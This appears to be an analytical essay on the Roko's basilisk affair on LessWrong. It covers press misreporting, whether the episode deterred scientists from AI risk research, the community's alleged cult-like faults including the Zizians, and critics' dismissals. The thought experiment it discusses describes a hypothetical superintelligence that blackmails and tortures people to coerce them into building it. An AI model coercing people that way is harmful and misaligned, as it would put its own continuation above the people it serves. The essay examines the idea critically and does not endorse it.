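| July 2012 | BetaBeat / New York Observer | Colour in a profile of futurists | Labels the breakdown a rumour |
| July 2014 | Slate | Evidence about the character of rationalists | Overstates belief and distress |
| November 2014 | xkcd | Joke | Implies a group of believers |
| May 2018 | The Conversation | Celebrity anecdote with a philosophy lesson | Garbles Newcomb's problem |
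| October 2025 | New Statesman | Guilt by association | Correct on Musk and Grimes |
| September 2026 | Defector | Dismissal of extinction warnings | Omits Roko's conclusion |
| Autumn 2026 | The Contrarian | Extinction talk as an excuse for companies | Right about the ban, wrong about Yudkowsky's role |

### The claim that Roko urged people to donate

Rob Bensinger, a LessWrong member, announced the end of the ban in October 2015 and corrected mistakes in how the story had been told. Although he was defending the site, he put much of the blame on its moderators. He looked most closely at the mistaken idea that Roko had been raising money.

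Roko's post was easy for careless readers to misread. It was addressed to donors and came a day after another post about how much an altruist should give up for the cause. Roko also suggested that a worried reader could "give even more to x-risk in an effort to avoid being punished". He withdrew this in the next sentence, because anyone who reasoned that way would become an even more likely target. RationalWiki's editors reprinted this core paragraph, in which Roko calls the punishment unjust but does not propose replacing CEV. He made that proposal in the comments, so anyone who read only the paragraph would miss what he wanted done about the threat.

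By 2015 RationalWiki's introduction described the basilisk as "an argument used" to suggest that people should adopt certain ideas about superintelligence "or even donate money to them". Bensinger asked who had used it that way and found that nobody cited an example. He thought the claim had spread by citogenesis, in which journalists repeat an unsourced statement from a wiki and so appear to confirm it. The website Outer Places told readers that Roko wanted everyone to appease an all-powerful AI, and Business Insider said the lesson was that people should help the robots.

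Bensinger attributed the mistake to confusing a conditional with an argument. Roko had said that if people built an AI on CEV, it would punish them. Someone who says this may want people to give money or not to build the AI. The difference matters because the first reading implies that someone used bad philosophy to extort money, while the second implies only that someone once posted bad philosophy on a blog.

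Some accounts partly reflect the correction. A 2021 version of *Roko's basilisk* no longer has the phrase "an argument used" and explains further down that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in CEV. Yet its introduction still presents the basilisk as a reason to support the development of such an AI. As of March 2026, Wikipedia's article describes the threat at length but never mentions that Roko wanted to replace CEV. Burneko writes that, on the basilisk's logic, the "wise course" is to help create the AI, and The Contrarian's writer says much the same. Neither accuses Roko personally of soliciting money. The mistake persists, but as a claim about the thought experiment rather than about Roko.

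### The claim that readers had breakdowns

This claim is based on two statements from July 2010. Roko reported that one person at SIAI had had terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice of psychological damage to "at least some readers". Neither of them mentioned a breakdown, but Tiku's 2012 article reported a rumour that one reader had had one.

RationalWiki's editors wrote more cautiously of "serious psychological distress" among some people who knew LessWrong's ideas, and by 2021 the sentence added that this happened even to people who were fairly sure the problem was silly. The MetaFilter post of June 2014 quotes the same sentence with an ellipsis at that point. A month later Auerbach reported in Slate that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown, whereas the earlier rumour had involved one reader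 and no named witness.

A Wikipedia article later stated, for a time, that Yudkowsky himself had said the post caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns. A former Wikipedia administrator, commenting on LessWrong, reported that he had checked the three cited sources and found the statement in none of them. He traced the claim to the Observer, and the Observer's version to Roko's remark about nightmares. Slate's version is closer to Wikipedia's, since both attribute the claim about breakdowns to Yudkowsky. The administrator also left out Yudkowsky's deletion notice, which is better evidence of harm than anything Roko wrote, though Yudkowsky gave no names, numbers or details.

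The claim was hard to remove from Wikipedia. Another commenter insisted that nobody could disprove it to the site's standard, since Yudkowsky had never specifically denied that breakdowns influenced him. The administrator replied that this reversed the burden of proof, because an encyclopedia needs good evidence to include a claim but not to remove one.

By March 2026 Wikipedia's editors had replaced the mention of breakdowns with "reports of panicked users", later "dismissed as exaggerations or inconsequential". That slightly understates the reaction, given Yudkowsky's notice and the frightened readers who wrote to RationalWiki for help. Other outlets kept the more dramatic account. Grunge's *Roko's basilisk* credits Slate for the statement that users' "uproar and stress" caused the deletion, then quotes Roko's regret at having met such ideas, which he expressed more than four months later.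 24sata adds claims of insomnia and deep existential fear.

Winey writes in the 2026 blog post *Roko Cuckoo!* that the founder deleted the thread because users were having "actual panic attacks and nightmares". Much of the post looks like an answer pasted from a chatbot, with stray source labels such as "Medium" still between the paragraphs. If so, the mistake can now also reach people who ask a chatbot about the basilisk and get the tabloid version in a confident tone.

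### The claim that Yudkowsky thought the argument was true

Yudkowsky's reply to Roko contained the phrase "a genuinely dangerous thought", which can look like a verdict on Roko's argument when quoted alone. Yudkowsky is largely responsible for this reading. Wikipedia's editors adopted it for a while, giving the phrase as his reason for deleting Roko's post. The former administrator objected that Yudkowsky disputed this reading and that the original text fitted both readings, so the editors should have quoted it and reported the disagreement without choosing a side.

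Wikipedia's March 2026 article contains both versions. In the section on reactions, its editors explain that Yudkowsky rejected Roko's idea but did not want readers to have nightmares, and worried that some variant might work. Under "Legacy", they put his phrase and Slate's headline in the same sentence, so a reader who skims may think Slate and Yudkowsky agree that the basilisk is terrifying. They also date his public regret to 2015, when the ban ended, although their footnote dates it to August 2014.

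The Contrarian says only that Yudkowsky considered the theory "so dangerous" that he banned it. This is close to what he told readers in 2010, and it is harder to fault than the other errors. But the danger exists only if some version of the argument works, and a reader who isn't told that Yudkowsky disbelieved this version will assume that he accepted it.

### The claim that LessWrong believed Roko

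Within months of the deletion of Roko's post, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote that LessWrong members "really do believe" in the danger. Later editors retreated from this claim. In the 2021 version, they state that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true, but that both accept almost all of its premises. They also report that some commenters on the post thought reading it had put them in greater danger, and that some members looked for ways to erase the traces of their lives so that no AI could reconstruct them. When Auerbach wrote "freaked out," he attributed the reaction of these few people to the community.

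Bensinger answered that a post on LessWrong carried no endorsement from other members, and that commenters had promptly rejected this one. The site's own wiki page, *Roko's basilisk*, also describes it as "broadly rejected". Wikipedia quotes Gwern, a well-known LessWrong member, as saying that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders who knew no such people could describe them so confidently. All three accounts come from interested parties. Michael Anissimov, formerly MIRI's advocacy director and a less friendly witness, complained in 2013 that people were "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously". He evidently believed in it to some degree, and his complaint suggests that others did not.

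The only figures on anxiety about the basilisk come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former members, which RationalWiki reproduces. Of the 1,606 people asked whether they had ever felt any, 1,275 (79.4%) said no, 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worried about everything, and 142 (8.8%) simply said yes. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not represent the whole group. People can also feel anxious about an argument they reject, so probably fewer than 142 believed it. Even so, about one respondent in eleven is too many to call the distress imaginary, and the leader of a later fringe group, the Zizians, took the threat literally.

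Recent writers seldom claim outright that most rationalists believe in the basilisk. Burneko calls it "popular" among them, and the Hinternet essayist says, correctly, that they "brought us" the idea. A writer quoted in *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog item that draws on Slate's account, concedes that some of the people he calls doomers do not believe in any version of the basilisk, but argues that the story still shows what powers rationalists imagine a superintelligence would have. Bensinger's corrections cannot rebut this argument, because Yudkowsky and his colleagues do think, independently of Roko's story, that a superintelligence could do almost anything, and they would readily say so.

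## The view that the episode drove scientists away

People on LessWrong were worrying about what scientists would think of the affair two years before any journalist wrote about the basilisk. In the December 2010 argument over the ban, one commenter told Yudkowsky that the censorship made Friendly AI "look like a joke" and its leading scholar look ridiculous, and that it made it much harder to get anyone outside SIAI's circle to take the subject seriously as a scholarly field. The commenter thought the two of them roughly agreed on how threatening Roko's idea was, but they disagreed about how much harm suppressing it did. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky's position as leader led him to underestimate that harm. Most members who opposed the ban came from outside his circle and could more easily imagine how it looked to a stranger.

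*Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a LessWrong essay from August 2010, is the fullest statement of the general worry. In it, a graduate student in pure mathematics described meeting many clever people who he wished would think about existential risk. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and the student believed this made them less interested in the subject than if they had never heard of him. He even said that donating to SIAI probably did more harm than good.

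This is second-hand evidence about an unstated number of acquaintances. The student's complaint was about Yudkowsky's remarks on his own importance, not the basilisk. In one such remark, Yudkowsky said that if a meteorite hit him, a colleague would take over responsibility for seeing the planet through to safety. In 2014 the student added a note saying that his picture of SIAI had been somewhat unrepresentative, and that his concerns were legitimate but less important than he had thought.

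In the top comment under the essay, a reader called the Roko affair "an extreme PR disaster" and was surprised that almost nobody on the site seemed to realise it. The commenter argued that a stranger who read about the episode would be irrational not to suspect a cult, unless they had also seen much of the site's best work.

These critics and later ones describe several ways the story could drive scientists away from AI risk research. Busy scientists may skip the research because of the story. Those already interested may stay away because colleagues would laugh at them. Others who could put up with any one strange idea may give up when they hear several together.

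### Deciding what not to read

Nobody has time to examine every field that is said to be important, so people use reputation to choose which ones to look at. Another LessWrong post, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, lists this first among its reasons to care about public relations, arguing that without a good reputation SIAI could not get people to read Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality.

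Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives an idea of how much one bad story could matter. In an invented example, a computer scientist gives even odds that AI risk is a serious field, and thinks 30% of fields that are not serious produce a story like the basilisk, against 10% of serious ones. Among 200 fields, half of them serious, ten serious fields and thirty others would have such a story. Only ten of those forty are serious, so after hearing the story she should lower her estimate that AI risk is serious from 50% to 25%.

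Suppose also that reading a paper properly takes her an afternoon, and that she will do it only if she thinks the field has at least a one-in-three chance of being serious. Hearing the story then stops her from reading a paper she would otherwise have read.

The computer scientist made no mistake in reasoning. She had little evidence and little time, the one thing she had heard was discouraging, and she followed the rule that LessWrong itself recommended. Her case counts against a reply that the student attributed to Michael Vassar, then SIAI's president. As the student understood him, Vassar thought that people put off by remarks like Yudkowsky's were too irrational to be of much use anyway. Even LessWrong's members did not judge arguments purely on their merits. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, written that October, the student admitted that mistakes in his own follow-up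 posts had damaged his credibility, and that some of the people he most wanted to influence had stopped taking him seriously.

A reader who already knows the field, perhaps from reading several good papers or from a colleague who works on the subject, might start out 95% confident that it is serious. The same story then lowers her confidence to about 86%, but she keeps reading. If she also knows from Bensinger's 2015 post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, that LessWrong's users did not generally accept Roko's argument, she might think the story only 1.2 times as likely to come from a field that is not serious as from one that is.

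| Reader's estimate before hearing the story | After, if the story is 3 times likelier from an unserious field | After, if it is 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 45% |
| 95% | 86% | 94% |

One long-time LessWrong reader reported something close to the lower left of this table. He kept reading because he knew from experience that most people on the site were sane, but the affair made him significantly lower his estimate of SIAI's chances and seriously consider whether Yudkowsky had gone crazy.

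The best argument for the view that the episode drove scientists away is that the story could do lasting damage even though one good paper would outweigh it, because people who hear the story first may not read the paper. Suppose that a good paper is nine times as likely to come from a serious field as from an unserious one, and that a story like this is three times as likely to come from an unserious field. Someone who starts out 50% confident that the field is serious rises to 90% after reading the paper, then falls to 75% after hearing the story. Someone who hears the story first falls to 25%. Under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence makes no difference, so she would also end at 75% if she read the paper, but at 25% she doesn't open it.

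It also explains why a strange reputation hurts some thinkers more than others. During the December argument over whether to trust Yudkowsky, one member listed brilliant people with odd beliefs, including the logician Kurt Gödel, who believed in ghosts and feared being poisoned by refrigerator gases. Gödel's theorems were accepted anyway because other logicians could check the proofs. SIAI had much less for a sceptic to check in 2010, when Yudkowsky was still withholding the formal part of his decision theory. A commenter on the student's essay thought this was the deeper problem, and pointed out that people who study epidemics have better public relations because they have to get through peer review and win government grants.

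The factor of three is the weakest number in the calculation. Any forum where almost anyone can post will eventually host an absurd post, whether or not its subject is serious, so Roko's post alone should barely change a careful reader's view of the field. The founder's behaviour is better evidence, because a forum has only one founder and he was also the field's best-known advocate. The December commenter was therefore right to worry more about the censorship than about the post.

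The calculation also treats the reputation of a few people as the reputation of a whole field. That was a fair approximation in 2010, when one of SIAI's defenders conceded that there was hardly a field yet because too few people had thought seriously about the problem, but it is a poor one in 2026, when engineers at AI companies issue their own warnings. A reader can now conclude that Yudkowsky ran his forum badly and still want to know whether the engineers are right.

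### Fear of ridicule

A researcher may know that the story is a poor guide to the field and still keep away because she thinks her colleagues don't. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* describes this as a social effect on top of the direct one. Even people whom Yudkowsky had not put off would avoid the subject, for fear of being associated with claims that others found not credible.

LessWrong's authors had convinced the writer of the top comment, for example, that the world should take technological risks much more seriously, but after the Roko affair this person wondered whether to remain associated with the site, even as an occasional commenter. The writer mentioned no job or grant at stake, and a young lecturer without a permanent post has far more to lose.

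A few hostile colleagues are enough to make caution sensible. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five people on a hiring committee independently has a one in five chance of holding the story against her. The chance that at least one does is 67%. If one determined sceptic can block an application, she has good reason to choose another topic, even though four out of five academics would not hold the story against her.

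Correcting the story helps less with the researcher than with the busy reader, because she has to learn what really happened and also know that her colleagues have learned it.

She may not abandon the problem altogether. She could work on a related question and describe it in terms that nobody connects with LessWrong. AI risk research would then appear to lose a recruit and might lose a collaborator, but some of the work would still get done. This makes the effect hard to measure, since a researcher who hides her interest looks much like one who has none.

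Members also worried about who would leave. Yudkowsky had written about the "evaporative cooling" of groups, comparing them to a liquid that cools as its fastest molecules escape. When a group embarrasses itself, the members with the most doubts leave first, and those who remain are on average more committed and less inclined to object. If the people who care most about scientific respectability leave, the group will seem stranger to the next scientist who visits. One commenter complained in December that Yudkowsky used to take this danger seriously but now seemed to be speeding up the process.

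The reaction to the student's essay suggests that the process had not gone far by August 2010. Another reader observed that once one person on LessWrong started being critical, others came "out of the woodwork", which is not how a cult behaves. But critics who left quietly don't appear in these threads, so the threads can't show how many people had already gone.

### Several strange ideas at once

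Wildeford (2014), then writing as Peter Hurford, argued in *You have a set amount of "Weirdness Points". Spend them wisely* that people take a speaker less seriously with each unusual opinion, because one odd belief makes the speaker's other beliefs look odd too. He advised treating an audience's tolerance as limited and using it for the ideas that matter most. He admitted that his evidence was not very strong and said he was sceptical of it.

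The basilisk uses up this budget quickly. A computer scientist who asks what it is has to hear about superintelligence, humanity's extrapolated wishes, bargains between agents who never meet and the torture of simulated people. If she asks about Roko's way out, she also hears about lottery tickets in parallel worlds. She may have been ready to discuss superintelligence but not the rest. LessWrong's wiki page on the basilisk calls it an apparent example of Hurford's point and describes the combination of ideas as stranger than the sum of its parts.

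Ordinary Bayesian updating can produce part of this effect. If a reader is 90% sure that a field is serious, and each strange idea is three times as likely to come from a field that isn't, her confidence falls to 75% after one such idea, 50% after two and 25% after three. The second and third ideas each lower it more than the first did. If she stops listening when her confidence drops below 60%, she will keep listening after any one of the ideas but not after two.

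However, this counts every idea as separate evidence, and these ideas were closely related. A careful reader who knows that a forum discusses both superintelligence and decision theory should not be very surprised that somebody combined them, and would subtract less for each further idea. Hurford was describing how audiences do react, though, and they may leave even if their reaction is unfair.

If he is right, lifting the ban could not have solved the whole problem. The December commenter blamed the censorship, but if LessWrong had allowed free discussion, an outsider who came across the basilisk there would still have seen a forum spending its time refuting it.

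The wiki page's editors concede that, for someone trying to interest more people in controlling AI, ideas like Roko's may drive away conventional theoretical computer scientists, though they may also attract people who like unorthodox thinking. The rest of the page defends LessWrong, so its editors had no motive to exaggerate the damage. But they say only that this may happen, and they name no scientist who left.

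### What the view predicts

If the story put scientists off, those who know it should cite it when they explain why they ignore AI risk. They should also be more dismissive of AI risk than similar colleagues who have never heard the story. If researchers feared ridicule, they would also show more interest in private or anonymously than under their own names.

If scientists didn't mention the episode in interviews, that would count against the view without refuting it. In the student's account, a listener who hears an incredible claim half-consciously holds it against the speaker's whole cause. Years later she may remember only that the subject seemed disreputable, and tell an interviewer that she never got round to it.

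Interest should also fall, or at least grow more slowly, after heavy coverage rather than after the deletion itself. Few scientists outside LessWrong's readership can have stayed away because of the basilisk in 2010 or 2011, since hardly any of them would have heard of it. In the discussion of the student's essay, one commenter guessed that most people at that summer's Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, didn't know that Yudkowsky had deleted a post. That guess was reasonable, but the commenter also doubted that anybody would ever publish an account of the deletion, and someone did in less than two years. Any large loss should begin after the Slate article of July 2014, and there should be signs of another after Musk and Grimes made the basilisk celebrity news in May 2018.

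## The view that the story shows a real fault

A critic can grant that the basilisk never put off a single scientist and still think the episode matters. On this view, people who call it a publicity problem are worrying about how the community looks when they should be asking what is wrong with it. The blogger Chris Hallquist stated the claim in the title of a December 2014 post, "Roko's Basilisk illustrates the problems with the LessWrong community", which the anthropologist Beth Singler lists among her sources in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* The argument behind it has three premises and a conclusion:

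1. Yudkowsky silenced a subject on his own authority.
2. He asked members to trust reasoning that they could not inspect.
3. The idea frightened some of the people who met it.
4. Therefore the community's methods can lead people into harmful beliefs.

Many critics go further and claim that people worried about AI risk hold their beliefs as cult members do, through authority, fear and isolation. The ban is evidence of authority, and the nightmares are evidence of fear. There is less evidence of isolation, because LessWrong was a public website and its members also complained about the ban on other sites.

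### Authority and secrecy

Nobody disputes that Yudkowsky acted on his own authority, but members did not behave like followers. They argued with him on his own site and told him he was making his field look like a joke, and one tried to blackmail him into no longer deleting comments. He deleted comments that revived Roko's idea but left up much of the criticism of the ban.

None of this open argument changed the policy. While the ban was still in force, one member wrote that the site existed to help people recognise and respond to their mistakes, so Yudkowsky would surely have lifted the ban if he had come to disagree with it. If he was incapable of that, the member added, it implied "very bad things about everything we do here". Yudkowsky admitted in August 2014 that he had acted foolishly, and the announcement that the ban had ended came fourteen months later. Anyone can lose their temper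 once, so the delay is better evidence of a fault than his first outburst.

The premise about secret reasoning is only partly true. Members who had read Roko's post before it was removed could judge his argument for themselves, and most of them rejected it. But Yudkowsky was also asking members to trust his guess that some other version might work, which they could not judge because nobody had written one. A virologist who thinks a method is too dangerous to publish can at least show it to a few independent colleagues.

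Yudkowsky had also given more than one reason for the ban. One member complained that the notice about psychological harm and the earlier reply about superintelligences blackmailing people were very different explanations. A defender speculated about a third. If even two to four frightened readers had sold most of what they owned and given the money to SIAI, organisations that monitor cults would have had a real case against it, and Yudkowsky might have panicked at the thought. This made another member angrier. That member found leaders who would deliberately deceive members "cultish as hell", and thought that if one subject had unpublished rules, others might too.

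### Fear and belief

The 2016 survey showed that some people felt distress, but the critics' conclusion is about what members believed, and no one has shown that many of them accepted Roko's reasoning. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a post by a blogger outside the community, treats the idea as absurd and mostly a meme for mocking LessWrong, but concedes that it is unclear how seriously anyone took it.

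RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* charges that LessWrong accepts almost all the premises of the basilisk argument. This is less damning than it sounds, because someone who finds the one bad step in an argument can accept the others and still reject the conclusion, and LessWrong members could say which step they rejected.

A critic on LessWrong argued that ordinary atheists laugh when someone describes the basilisk to them, so whatever frightened people on LessWrong must be something that sets LessWrong apart. A defender replied that most people on LessWrong laughed too, so the cause must be something particular to the frightened few, perhaps a condition such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. Neither had figures. An atheist who laughs has probably heard a two-sentence version, without the decision theory that makes the threat look possible. To settle the matter, somebody would have to explain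 the argument properly to people who resemble LessWrong readers but have never read the site, and count how many were frightened.

The defender conceded, however, that LessWrong's norm against dismissing ideas merely for being weird might weaken a person's defences against bad ones. A new idea also spreads unchecked until someone works out the objections to it. If that is right, a community that takes weird ideas seriously needs to publish its refutations quickly, but the ban held them back.

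The critic also argued that if the basilisk harmed a significant number of people, something was wrong with how they had learned to think, and if it harmed very few, the moderators had exaggerated or were making excuses. The second possibility would also be a fault, but in one man's judgement as a moderator, and it would give little evidence of how other members reasoned.

Yudkowsky is the critics' best example. He had done more than anyone to develop the community's methods, and they led him to fear a machine that did not exist and to withhold reassurance from the readers who needed it. The episode therefore shows that these methods can lead people into harmful beliefs. The methods of economics and medicine have done so too, however, and critics would need more than this episode to show that LessWrong's methods do so unusually often.

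### The comparison with religion

Other critics think the basilisk shows that a community of atheists has rebuilt religion. Wikipedia's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes Auerbach, who wrote in Slate that the basilisk and the singularity (the expected arrival of superintelligent AI) bring about "the equivalent of God itself".

Roko's Basilisk is usually compared to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that a person should bet on God's existence because a mistaken believer loses little and a mistaken unbeliever may lose everything. *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, a post on the science blog The Last Word on Nothing, goes through the possible outcomes and finds the same bargain in both cases, with an all-powerful and benevolent being that tortures anyone who fails to support it.

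Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk both use a huge punishment to make up for a small probability, and both face the objection that a rival god or AI might punish people for obeying the wrong one. But nobody can create Pascal's God or prevent him from existing, whereas Roko's AI will exist only if people build it. Pascal wanted his readers to believe in God, while Roko wanted his to choose a different AI design.

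Singler's claims are more careful than those of many people who make the comparison. She announced the research in *dont read this post* (2016), where she said she wanted to know how LessWrong drew a moral boundary between the religious and the secular, and would not debate whether the thought experiment was logical or valid. In the 2017 article that followed, she treats the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own as implicit religion, a term for religious patterns in places that people consider secular. She finds this notable because LessWrong set rationality against religion and derided "Goddists". She told The Last Word on Nothing it was interesting that such an explicitly secular community was adopting "religious categories, narratives and tropes".

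The comparison with religion is a fair point about how the community sees itself. People who believe they have reasoned their way free of religion may fail to notice when they are repeating it, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether they expect a godlike AI because of the evidence or because the story is familiar. But the resemblance alone isn't enough to tell which. People who feared nuclear war in 1962 were afraid of real missiles, even though the war they imagined was very like Armageddon.

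The comparison to religion also doesn't depend on Roko's post. Singler's references include Robert Geraci's book *Apocalyptic AI*, which came out in 2010, the year of the post, and a 2012 exchange over a paper titled "Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic", meaning based on faith. The journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky for Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* cited Yudkowsky's beliefs and the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead as examples of smart people believing preposterous things. The journalist and Yudkowsky had already had one unsuccessful conversation in 2008, before Roko's post.

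### The Zizians

Auerbach's deeper worry in Slate was about people who think they have risen above conventional morality. The events of 2010 gave this worry little support, since neither Roko nor Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would torture a few people for the greater good. A critic writing today would more likely point to the Zizians, a small group of vegan anarchists associated with Jack LaSota, a blogger known as Ziz.

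The group formed around the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area and then turned against that community's institutions, accusing them of discriminating against transgender people and of ignoring animals in their plans for friendly AI. According to *The Zizians*, an archived page that warns readers about the group, masked protesters once disrupted an alumni reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Police responded as they would to a mass shooting, with a SWAT team and a helicopter, and found the protesters unarmed.

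The Associated Press article *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) links six deaths since 2022 to the Zizians. The table lists the allegations and the status of each case as reported during 2026.

| Event | Who died | Allegation | State of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the landlord Curtis Lind, California, 2022 | A member of the group | Members of the group attacked Lind | Two members awaiting trial |
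| Shooting in Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle arranged it and was in the house | Murder charges since June 2026; she says she is innocent |
| Killing of Lind, January 2025 | Lind | Maximilian Snyder killed him | Snyder faces a charge over the killing |
| Shootout in Vermont, January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member | Teresa Youngblut opened fire on agents | She has pleaded not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

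These charges have not been proved in court. When prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko, the district attorney said that if she had not pulled the trigger she was "certainly aligned with those who did", according to *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (Ramer, 2026). WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that he also acknowledged that "we don't have a smoking gun". His evidence includes shell casings from her backyard that match those at her parents' house. It also includes a list she allegedly made of mistakes such as leaving the casings behind, according to PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026). More than a year before the charge, she had released a 20-page handwritten letter calling the accusation false, according to CBS News's *Daughter with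 ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania*.

In the Vermont case, Youngblut's lawyer complained in July 2026 that he had waited 18 months for prosecutors to share their evidence and had received little, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026). LaSota has pleaded not guilty to possessing firearms as a fugitive. Ngo, whose report *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* is hostile to LaSota throughout, acknowledges that prosecutors have not charged her with any of the killings.

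The apparent motives in these cases are mostly familiar. Zajko had fallen out with her parents over how she lived. Lind was the main witness against several members. The Vermont shooting began when agents stopped a car. The Associated Press says the group shared radical views on veganism, gender identity and AI, and does not mention the basilisk.

The evidence that the basilisk influenced the Zizians comes from the group's own writing. Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* states that the idea heavily influenced them and quotes LaSota's blog in support. She appears to have taken the threat literally, which supports the critics because other people followed her. But her belief doesn't explain the deaths, since a person who gave in to the basilisk would help to build an AI, and shooting a retired couple or a border agent doesn't help to build one.

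An idea related to the basilisk supports this view better than the basilisk does. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist and animal welfare researcher, interviewed ten people connected with troubled rationalist groups for the Asterisk magazine article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan attributes the Zizians' violence to "an obscure version of decision theory" that required them to always escalate when threatened.

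That resembles the reason rationalists give for not fearing the basilisk, which works only if whoever makes the threat can predict the refusal. Suppose someone loses 10 points by giving in to a threat and 100 by fighting. Giving in to ten threats loses as much as fighting once, so a policy of always fighting is better only if it prevents more than nine threats in ten. The policy can't deter people who have never heard of it. Border agents who stop a car don't know its occupants' views on decision theory, and they will shoot back if someone shoots at them.

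Brennan's evidence for this explanation is suggestive but limited. The group has no former members to interview, and Brennan calls any account of its internal life "inherently speculative". But Brennan and the interviewees were sure of the motive, because the Zizians had argued seriously for their theory long before the violence. Snyder's case also supports the explanation, if the charge against him is true. He seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so nobody had much chance to control him through isolation or lack of sleep.

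### Why some rationalist groups go wrong

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups in the rationalist community with very strange beliefs, some of them harmless. Besides the Zizians, the article describes Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp whose leader faces allegations of rape, and Leverage Research, an organisation that set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Some Leverage researchers came to believe in demons, and its factions fought each other with occult rituals.

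Most of Brennan's interviewees said the groups' beliefs were the core of the problem, though many academics who study such groups think beliefs matter less than the leader's manipulation. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing a goal even by unusual or forbidden means. A mistake in decision theory that would be harmless in a doctoral thesis can be very dangerous to someone who has both these habits and plans to live by the theory.

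Brennan's article supports the critics' conclusion far better than Roko's post does, though it never mentions the basilisk. It also supports their complaint about reasoning that nobody can inspect. Research groups at Leverage kept their work secret even from one another, so the healthier groups could not see the problems in the others.

Brennan gives much less support to the idea that Yudkowsky is a cult leader. In Brennan's account, he has stayed out of most community-building, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages isolation. But his early essays did create some of the demand for one, because they seemed to promise a way of thinking that would solve readers' problems and place them among the few who would shape humanity's future. Some readers arrived wanting an authority to remake them, and when the ordinary community disappointed them, they were vulnerable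 to anyone who offered to do it. Many were also poor, ill or estranged from their families. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who knew members of both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that such people "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities".

Fear of AI catastrophe made matters worse, because people who thought humanity might soon die out, and who lacked the skills to help, attached themselves to any project that promised to make them useful. Anna Salamon, CFAR's director, has similarly called the belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everyone "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics", in a remark that Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* quotes.

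The same belief helped Mike Blume. He was depressed and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, the first rationalist group house, and he got out of bed by telling himself that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities. Brennan thinks the difference was how people spent their days. Groups that wrote code or published papers found out when they were wrong. The groups that went bad spent ten hours at a time discussing one another's motives, often with little outside contact.

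It is unclear whether rationalists form such groups more often than other people. One interviewee suspected that they are not more dysfunctional, only "more interestingly dysfunctional", since a murder with a philosophical justification attracts more attention than one without. Brennan takes this possibility seriously and has no figures to rule it out. Half a dozen groups could be many or few for a community with thousands of members, many of them young and struggling.

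### From the community to its claims about AI

Even if the critics are right about all these faults, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Whether a machine far more capable than people would be dangerous depends on how such machines work and what their makers do, not on anything that happened on LessWrong.

The faults matter to a reader who has to rely on someone else's judgement. A mathematician can check a proof without considering its author's character, but nobody can check a statement like "I put the chance of extinction at 90%" in the same way. That statement summarises the speaker's judgement, so bad judgement elsewhere is a reason to give it less weight. Yudkowsky's record should count most heavily against claims like the one he made in 2010, that a danger is real but too risky to explain, and much less against an argument he sets out in full.

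Brennan advises readers to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, particularly if it concludes that harming others is permissible or that nothing else matters. The advice also applies to some arguments for AI catastrophe, which are long and abstract and make everything else look trivial. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, the whole argument has about a 33% chance of being right. That is a good reason not to be certain of the conclusion, but a one-in-three chance of human extinction would still be alarming. To lower the figure much further, a sceptic needs evidence about AI showing that particular steps are weak.

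## The view that it made little difference or helped

The story may have done very little harm to the reputation of AI risk research. On this view, the people who cite it had already rejected the subject for other reasons, and critics would call the field a cult even if Roko had never posted. The story may even have helped, because a forum notorious for strange ideas attracts people who enjoy them. The two claims are independent, and there is better evidence for the first claim.

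### Cult charges that leave out the basilisk

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult", compared it to the apocalyptic sects of Western history, and warned that some cults end in violence. He never mentioned the basilisk, although he had a motive to use any embarrassing story he could find. His firm invests in AI companies, and he wanted governments to let them build as fast as they could. He also knew some of the community's writing, since he linked to Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and to a LessWrong post about life at MIRI.

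Andreessen gives his reasons for dismissing the danger before he describes AI risk advocates as a cult. He writes that AI is mathematics and code, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also complains that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. Someone who believed these arguments would reject AI risk whether or not its advocates formed a cult.

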